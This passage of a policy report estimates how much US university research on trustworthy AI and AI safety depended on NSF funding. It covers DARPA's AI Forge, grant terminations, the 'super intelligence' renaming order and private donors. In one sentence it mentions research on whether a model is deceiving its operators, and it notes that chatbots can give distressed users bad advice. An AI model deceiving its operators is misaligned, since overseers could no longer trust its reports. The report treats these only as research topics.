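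The case against AI Forge is that it narrows safety research to what the military and intelligence agencies need. A care robot for older adults, which SLES funded, would not obviously fit, nor would research on fairness or on involving the public in AI design. Even when the technical problem is the same, AI Forge's purpose can limit which answers are useful. One of its robustness challenges concerns continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use, so an attacker can feed it misleading data. In its agenda, DARPA "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make it secure. An AI Forge team could still conclude, as an SLES team could have, that such a system is too unpredictable to use, but the sponsor has already rejected that conclusion.

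The open-source rule partly addresses this objection. Teams are expected to release their work under a permissive license, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. DARPA also limits the projects to fundamental research, and in June it told universities not to respond if they wouldn't share their intellectual property. A hospital could therefore use a method for tracing an agent's mistakes even if a team developed it for military logistics. But open results don't help with problems that the agenda leaves out.

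The short grants are probably a bigger weakness than the military purpose. An AI Forge project could spend up to $1.5 million in 12 months, while the largest SLES projects had the same maximum for four years. A laboratory with experienced staff can use that money well. But a doctorate takes about five years, so a professor can't responsibly recruit a student with only one year's funding, and a theorem may take more than a year to prove. SLES grants lasted long enough to train people, so AI Forge will work better as an addition to such grants than as a replacement for them.

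### Institutes and individual grants

NSF also continued to fund work on trust through its AI institutes. On July 29, 2025, six days after the Action Plan came out, it announced $100 million for five institutes and a hub to connect them. Brown University leads one of the institutes, the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA), which received about $20 million. ARIA studies how to build assistants that people can trust and that respond appropriately to their situation, especially in mental health care.

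Like TRAILS, ARIA addresses the problem of people trusting AI too much. This is particularly dangerous in mental health, because someone in distress may follow bad advice from a chatbot that sounds caring. The other institutes in the announcement focus mainly on scientific and mathematical research, so only part of the $100 million counts as funding for trustworthy AI, even by a broad definition.

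NSF has also funded language model safety through individual grants, including OpenTrustLLM and a project on standardized safety evaluation. Such grants let researchers propose their own problems, as SLES did, but they don't reserve money for safety research.

### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The administration argues that the old name understates what current systems can do.

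Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, such as a delivery drone's steering software. AI researchers, by contrast, normally use "superintelligence" for a mostly hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field.

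NSF has begun to comply. Its main AI page, *Super Intelligence*, now states that the agency has invested in "super intelligence research since the early 1960s", though the page's link for finding "funding in SI" still runs a search for "artificial intelligence". CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

There is no sign that the order changed any funding. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, notes that the order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. It therefore left the remaining SLES projects unchanged. NSF's page lists more than $700 million a year for AI but doesn't connect that sum to the order. The second AI Forge agenda uses CAISI's new name but still uses the terms AI interpretability, AI control and AI assurance for its own subjects.

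The order could make the funding harder to track. The law firm Wiley expects agencies to use the new term in future calls for proposals (*Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). If they do, anyone who estimates NSF's spending from keywords, as the Federation of American Scientists did, will have to search for both terms, and will also find grants labelled "super intelligence" that have nothing to do with systems more capable than people.

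Changing the legal definition of AI could have larger effects. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, 60 days to draft a legal definition of super intelligence and consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. Wiley lists the laws authorizing NSF's research among those Congress might then need to amend. If the new definition covered only the most advanced systems, work on drones, cars and small models might no longer qualify for AI programs. Only Congress can make that change, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has said that from 2027 Congress will use the term only for models at or near true superintelligence.

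## How much university safety research depended on NSF, and what it lost

Before the cuts, NSF probably supplied about two-fifths of the money for trustworthy AI research at US universities. Its share of the money for safety research on advanced models was smaller, perhaps a fifth, and has since shrunk because private donors now give far more. Both figures are estimates because nobody publishes a total for either field. The federal statistics behind them are reliable but cover all of computing. Acknowledgements in safety papers are more specific, but many papers list no funder. Lists of private donations include amounts but rarely show how much reached a university.

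### NSF's share of university computing

NSF funds 78 percent of federally supported basic research in academic computer science, according to the Computing Research Association's *NSF FY2025 Request*, written in March 2024. This is the figure people quote most often. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, NSF's statistical office, gives a similar one. Its *Federal obligations for basic research performed at higher education institutions* reports that federal agencies committed $894 million to basic computing research at universities in fiscal 2024, and that NSF provided 81 percent of it.

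The share is that high because it excludes applied research and all non-federal money. Including applied research lowers NSF's share of the federal total to 60 percent, according to NCSES's *Federal obligations for research performed at higher education institutions*.

NCSES also surveys universities about their research spending. Its latest survey mostly covers July 2023 to June 2024, before the cuts. Universities spent $3,956 million on computing research and development that year. The federal government paid for 66 percent of this, the universities themselves 22 percent, businesses 5 percent and nonprofit organizations 3 percent (NCSES, *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*). NSF provided $910 million, less than the Department of Defense's $1,151 million (NCSES, *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*).

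NSF provides roughly 25 percent of federal support for AI research at US colleges and universities, according to its undated fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence and American Innovation*. Schoeberl and Dohmen's *Spurring Science* (2023) found a higher share by counting grants. NSF made about 8,800 of the 19,459 federal AI grants awarded from 2017 to May 2023, or 45 percent. That count includes grants to companies, weights small and large grants equally, and leaves out contracts, which the military uses a lot.

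| Money or grants counted | NSF's part | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, basic computing research at universities | $722 million of $894 million | 81% |
| Federal, basic and applied computing research at universities | $866 million of $1,437 million | 60% |
| Federal AI grants, including those to companies | 8,800 of 19,459 | 45% |
| Federal, all computing research and development at universities | $910 million of $2,597 million | 35% |
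| Federal, AI research at universities | Not given | About 25% |
| All sources, all computing research and development at universities | $910 million of $3,956 million | 23% |

Department of Defense funding accounts for most of the drop from 60 to 35 percent. The department committed $294 million to computing research at universities, but universities reported spending almost four times that much of its money. Much of the difference is probably spending on development, which turns research into usable systems. University safety research seldom includes development, so the shares for basic and applied research describe it better.

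### Who paid for the papers

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined the funders named in papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 51 percent of the papers named a public or nonprofit funder and 10 percent named a large technology company. In machine learning, only 36 percent named a public or nonprofit funder and 53 percent named no funder. The shares for each type of funder are minimums, since researchers may not have acknowledged all their funding. They also include funders from every country, so NSF accounts for only part of the 36 percent.

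*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three machine-learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them as safety research in roughly the narrow sense, and interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers. The study then searched the texts for the names of known safety organizations and donors and found such a connection in about 600 papers. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next most common philanthropic donor appeared in ten.

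Safety papers are becoming less likely to have a connection to the specialist organizations or their donors. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that the compilers could search, 150 had one and 804 did not. NSF may well have funded some of the 804, but the compilers give no figure. If these papers resemble machine-learning papers in general, about a third would credit some public or nonprofit funder, and a smaller share would credit NSF.

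Even a full count of acknowledgements would not show what each funder contributed. *SoSBench* (2025), a test of language models' safety in six scientific fields, credits NSF, the Navy, the Air Force, DARPA, NASA, the Sloan Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, a foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The project also used a computing testbed that NSF supports. The acknowledgement doesn't show whether the other funders would have kept the project going without NSF, or whether it would have lost the one student who ran the experiments.

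### Two estimates

For trustworthy AI in the broad sense, the simplest assumption is that universities pay for it in the same way as for other computing research. The federal government supplies 66 percent of the money, and NSF supplies 60 percent of the federal money for basic and applied research:

0.66 × 0.60 = 0.40, or 40 percent.

If all the work were basic research, NSF's share would be 0.66 × 0.81, or 53 percent. If the Defense Department funded the same share of this work as it does of computing in general, NSF's share would be 23 percent. NSF's share was therefore plausibly between a quarter and a half. NSF's own figure of 25 percent for AI would put it at about 16 percent, but that figure seems to include large military projects that have little to do with trustworthiness.

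NSF's spending provides a check on this result. In fiscal 2024, CISE spent $342 million on AI, and NSF as a whole spent $636 million. The Federation of American Scientists found that 10 to 18 percent of CISE's AI money went to trustworthy AI, depending on whether grants with trustworthiness as a lesser aim are counted. Applying the low percentage to CISE's spending and the high one to the whole agency's gives $34 million to $114 million a year. If NSF supplied 40 percent of the total, universities spent between $86 million and $286 million on trustworthy AI, or 2 to 7 percent of their computing research spending, which is plausible.

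Safety in the narrow sense (alignment, interpretability and the oversight of advanced models) needs a different calculation because it has its own donors. NSF funding for the National Deep Inference Fabric averages $2.25 million a year. About a fifth of the SLES projects dealt with generative models or with learning what people want, so their share of NSF's $7.5 million a year is about $1.5 million. NSF's minimum contribution is therefore about $4 million a year. To estimate the maximum, we can replace the Fabric's funding with 2 percent of all NSF's AI money, the Federation's share for interpretability. That gives about $14 million a year, although some of the interpretability research concerns small or specialized models.

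*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put the main funders' spending in 2024 at $111 million, or about $101 million without NSF's SLES program. How much of this went to US universities is unknown, but if it was between a fifth and two-fifths, they received $20 million to $40 million. NSF's share was then between 9 percent, or 4/(4 + 40), and 41 percent, or 14/(14 + 20). The midpoints give 23 percent. Including universities' own money, military grants and gifts from companies would lower NSF's share.

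Under the same assumption about universities, NSF's share in 2025 would have been much lower, between 2 and 11 percent. This estimate uses the undated *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of private donors, which lists roughly $550 million in gifts that year. Some of the change comes from counting differently, since the newer list includes policy work and may count some gifts twice. But Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, reports that it more than doubled its giving in 2025, so at least some of the growth in private giving is real.

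The two fields therefore depended on NSF to different degrees. Professors who study whether a model is deceiving its operators can apply to several donors who consider that the most important problem in the world, while those who study whether a hospital's model works equally well for older patients have fewer specialist donors and compete for ordinary computing grants.

Even the narrow field also depended on NSF more than funding totals show. From 2000 to 2022, NSF funded more than 6,900 doctoral dissertations in AI and quantum science, or about 300 a year. Private donors now support some researchers who presumably trained on those grants. NSF also funds shared machines, so a student who runs an experiment on the National Deep Inference Fabric uses NSF's money even if a foundation pays her salary.

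### Four kinds of loss

By Scott's count, grants in all fields that NSF had stopped and not restored had $762 million unspent in June 2026. Computing made up about 7 percent of the value of the early terminations, which suggests that $55 million of the unspent money was for computing. AI was 35 percent of CISE's budget, so perhaps $19 million of that was for AI. Applying the Federation's proportions gives $2 million to $3 million for trustworthy AI. That estimate is probably too low, because the search by topic singled out work on bias and misinformation. The total would reach the rough ceiling of $19 million only if every AI grant that NSF stopped in computing concerned trustworthiness.

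For narrow safety, a 2 percent share comes to about $0.4 million. No narrow safety grant is publicly known to have ended permanently, including the SLES grants at Harvard and UCLA.

A grant's unspent balance can overstate the loss. By The Tech's figures, the terminated misinformation grant at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had drawn an average of about $2,600 a week. At that rate, it would have used about $26,000 of its remaining $368,087 in the ten weeks before its end date. Unless the university had been slow to claim its costs or the researchers had planned an extension, most of the balance would have gone back to the government anyway.

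NSF delayed a similar amount and then restored it. About half of the money in UCLA's suspended grants was unspent, so around $16 million of the $32.5 million for computing was unavailable for up to two weeks. The usual proportions give $0.6 million to $1 million of that for trustworthy AI. As a check, Shan's figures show that UCLA's suspended grants from Robust Intelligence and Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace were worth $4.9 million in full, so perhaps $2.5 million was unspent, and not all of it was for AI. Harvard's share of the delayed trustworthy AI money was probably about $1 million, if its NSF grants account for the $167 million fall in Grant Witness's estimate. Its researchers waited months. The two SLES grants could add up to $1 million.

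The missing SLES rounds are harder to call a loss because NSF had never promised them, though their value is easier to estimate. Two more years at the old rate would have offered $20 million, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy if it had repeated its earlier gift. AI Forge may eventually provide as much money for different work, but it has announced no awards.

The largest loss is probably the new awards that NSF did not make. The agency was on track to make about 8,000 fewer awards over fiscal 2025 and 2026 combined than it would have at its recent average. If AI's share of the missing awards matched its 7 percent share of NSF's budget, about 560 would have been for AI, including 56 to 101 for trustworthy AI. Counting only CISE's AI grants lowers the trustworthy AI estimate to 30 to 55. At the 2025 average of $700,000 each, the missing trustworthy AI awards would have been worth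 $20 million to $70 million across the two estimates.

This figure could be too high for two reasons. NSF planned to spend more under the AI label in 2025 than in 2024, so AI awards may have fallen by less than the average. Some of the money is also only delayed, since NSF paid for some grants in advance and can still award the withheld billion dollars in 2026. The field may recover some of the sum, but too late for students who needed a place in 2025.

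| Loss | Trustworthy AI | Narrow safety |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped and not restored | $2 million to $19 million | About $0.4 million, with no confirmed case |
| Delayed, then restored | $1 million to $5 million | Up to about $1 million |
| No SLES rounds in fiscal 2025 and 2026 | Up to $20 million | Up to about $4 million |
| New awards not made in fiscal 2025 and 2026 | $20 million to $70 million | $4 million to $8 million |

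The rows should not be added together, because the last two overlap. The average number of awards in earlier years included the SLES grants. All the ranges assume that safety research was affected in proportion to the fields around it, which only reading the individual grants could confirm.

Publications show no decline so far. Safety's share of papers at the three conferences rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. This is weak evidence that the cuts did no harm, because a 2026 paper often comes from a grant that began two or three years earlier. A shortage of new grants in 2025 would start to show in about 2027 or 2028. If the rest of the field keeps growing this fast, the effect might be hard to see even then.

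### Students, postdocs and bridge funding

Most grant money pays for people, so the missing awards can be counted as student positions. A typical NSF computing award provides about $195,000 a year, which supports one or two students. At that rate, $20 million to $70 million would have paid for roughly 100 to 700 years of student support, enough for 20 to 140 five-year doctorates. These are positions that never opened, and far fewer students of trustworthy AI are likely to have lost one they already had.

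NSF's own totals show a modest decline in the number of people its grants and programs supported across all of science, from about 330,000 in fiscal 2024 to just over 305,000 in 2025. The Coalition for National Science Funding, which lobbies for the agency, reported the 2025 figure (CNSF (2026)). If the two counts are comparable, the decline is about 8 percent.

The best-documented personal losses are outside AI safety. Scott Delaney of Grant Witness expected to lose his job at Harvard after the government canceled his medical grants, Physics Today reported. In computing, the effect of losing a grant depends on the laboratory's other funding. A professor with other grants can sometimes move a student to another project, but one whose only large grant is a CAREER award usually can't. Casey Fiesler's AI literacy grant was one of three that NSF had awarded her, according to Miller and Zimmer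 (2025).

The Computing Research Association predicts that a large cut would force researchers to leave the field. There seem to be no figures on how many safety researchers have gone to companies or abroad since 2025. Such figures would be hard to interpret, because AI researchers were leaving universities long before the cuts. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. Someone who left for an AI company in 2026 may have done so because a grant fell through, or because the company offered much more money and computing power.

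Bridge funding, the money a university uses to keep a project going between grants, is almost as poorly documented. Hoover, in *Federal Funding Dependency Varies Substantially by Research Field at R1 Universities*, found that the most research-intensive universities rely mainly on their own money when federal money runs short. Universities already spent $857 million of their own on computing research in fiscal 2024. Covering the $55 million of computing grants that NSF permanently terminated would have required a one-time increase of about 6 percent, while replacing all of NSF's computing money would require doubling their annual spending permanently. Universities could therefore plausibly have kept funding most students on terminated computing grants, but they had little prospect of making up for years of missing awards. There is no record of how many AI safety students they did keep funding.

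### Can donors and companies take NSF's place?

For narrow safety, the sums bear out what NSF's acting head, Stone, said about the growing role of philanthropy. The largest private donors in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, together with Schmidt Sciences, are:

| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
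| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Donors it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Its own funds, including investments |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |

Many of these numbers are best guesses. The forecast for Longview, for example, is double what it directed in the first half of the year. Even if the true total were half as large, Coefficient Giving alone would have given many times what NSF spent on narrow safety in 2024, which was at most $14 million. Schmidt Sciences expects to give as much in 2026 as NSF planned to give in both SLES rounds combined.

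Foreign governments also fund this research. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, does so through its Alignment Project, whose funding is additional to the sums in the table. *A genealogy of AI safety* says government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, naming Britain, Canada, Australia, the European Union and NSF. That may have been true then, but it is doubtful for 2025 because private giving has grown so fast. NSF is the only one of these funders whose main job is to support American universities.

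Much private money for safety research goes to organizations other than universities. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, secured over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is 1.5 times what NSF planned to give all the universities in SLES. This may be a good use of the money for safety research, because a nonprofit can hire engineers and doesn't have to teach, but it does little for a university that has lost a grant.

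Other funders are much less likely to replace NSF's support for trustworthy AI as a whole. Nonprofits and businesses together paid for $298 million of university computing research in fiscal 2024, about a third of what NSF paid. Hoover found that business funding in computing grew by 8.2 percent a year relative to its average since 2010. That adds at most $15 million a year, and at this pace businesses would take about 60 years to add as much as NSF provides. Businesses also have little short-term reason to pay for research on interpretability, cybersecurity or privacy, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (*Innovation Lightbulb*).

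#### Independence and openness

Private money for safety comes from few people. Coefficient Giving supplied over 70 percent of the 2025 total, so if the couple who fund it changed their minds, the narrow safety field could suffer more than it did from anything NSF did in 2025. The FTX Future Fund's collapse in 2022 showed how quickly a large donor can disappear. The OpenAI Foundation has a conflict of interest, because research that hurt OpenAI's business could reduce the foundation's own wealth. Ties to industry are already common among researchers. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a finding that 59 percent of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial links to large technology companies.

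NSF's independence is a weaker answer to such worries than it used to be, because the Ninth Circuit has preliminarily found that agencies cut grants for the views the grants seemed to express. A researcher who studies misinformation, a subject NSF has largely stopped funding, may now be safer with a foundation. Schmidt Sciences, for example, lists a project on deception and misinformation among those it supports. Several kinds of funder protect a field better than any one of them can, because a president, a billionaire and a company are unlikely to object to the same research at the same time.

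NSF publishes its calls and award abstracts, which makes it more open about its grants than most donors. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* could not establish how much Coefficient Giving, for example, gives in unannounced grants. Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its own research instead of applications, which favors researchers its staff already know. An open call like the one for SLES can also reach researchers they don't know. Donors are faster, though. Manifund, a small online platform that makes all its grants public, can pay within days instead of months.

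#### Training and choice of problems

Donors do pay for students. In January 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $1 million over two years for a Harvard team led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, according to Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*. The team studies whether language models form an internal picture of themselves and the person they are talking to. The grant provides $500,000 a year, more than most ordinary NSF computing grants, but ends well before a new doctoral student would finish. NSF grants of three or four years are also too short for that, but they had the advantage that a professor could expect another call for proposals the next year. The fall in new awards has made that expectation less reliable.

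Some training has moved outside universities. MATS, a fellowship program that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, led 48 of the conference papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, more than any other organization. Such fellowships can quickly turn a capable programmer into a safety researcher, but they are less suited to training people to prove new theorems in control theory.

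Private funding differs from NSF's most in the problems it supports. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* justifies paying academics for basic safety science on much the same grounds as the SLES investigators did. The foundation's projects include conformal guarantees for language models, multi-agent safety treated as a dynamic game, and automated stress tests. These projects apply SLES methods to systems that SLES mostly neglected. But the 27 grants in the foundation's 2025 round averaged about $370,000, compared with nearly $1 million in the first SLES round. Only one or two of the listed projects concern robots, and the program offers little to a team trying to make a power grid or a care robot safe.

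Research with human subjects is in a similar position. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says that a computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people use AI can cost hundreds of thousands. It also notes that OpenAI's past safety grants and the UK's Alignment Project were mainly for technical alignment work, which discourages researchers from proposing studies of people. NSF supported such studies through TRAILS and through its social sciences directorate, which the White House wants to close.

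The military is a more realistic replacement for NSF as a funder of much of the technical work. It already pays for more university computing than NSF does, and researchers who know both funders move between them. TRAILS reports that two of its members, Soheil Feizi and Furong Huang, are working with a colleague at New York University on a $1.8 million DARPA award to measure how robust language models are. Their results could be useful to hospitals as well as the military. DARPA and the large safety donors have shown less interest in how local governments choose AI systems or whether patients trust them too much, so that research has the fewest alternative sources of funding if NSF stops paying for it.
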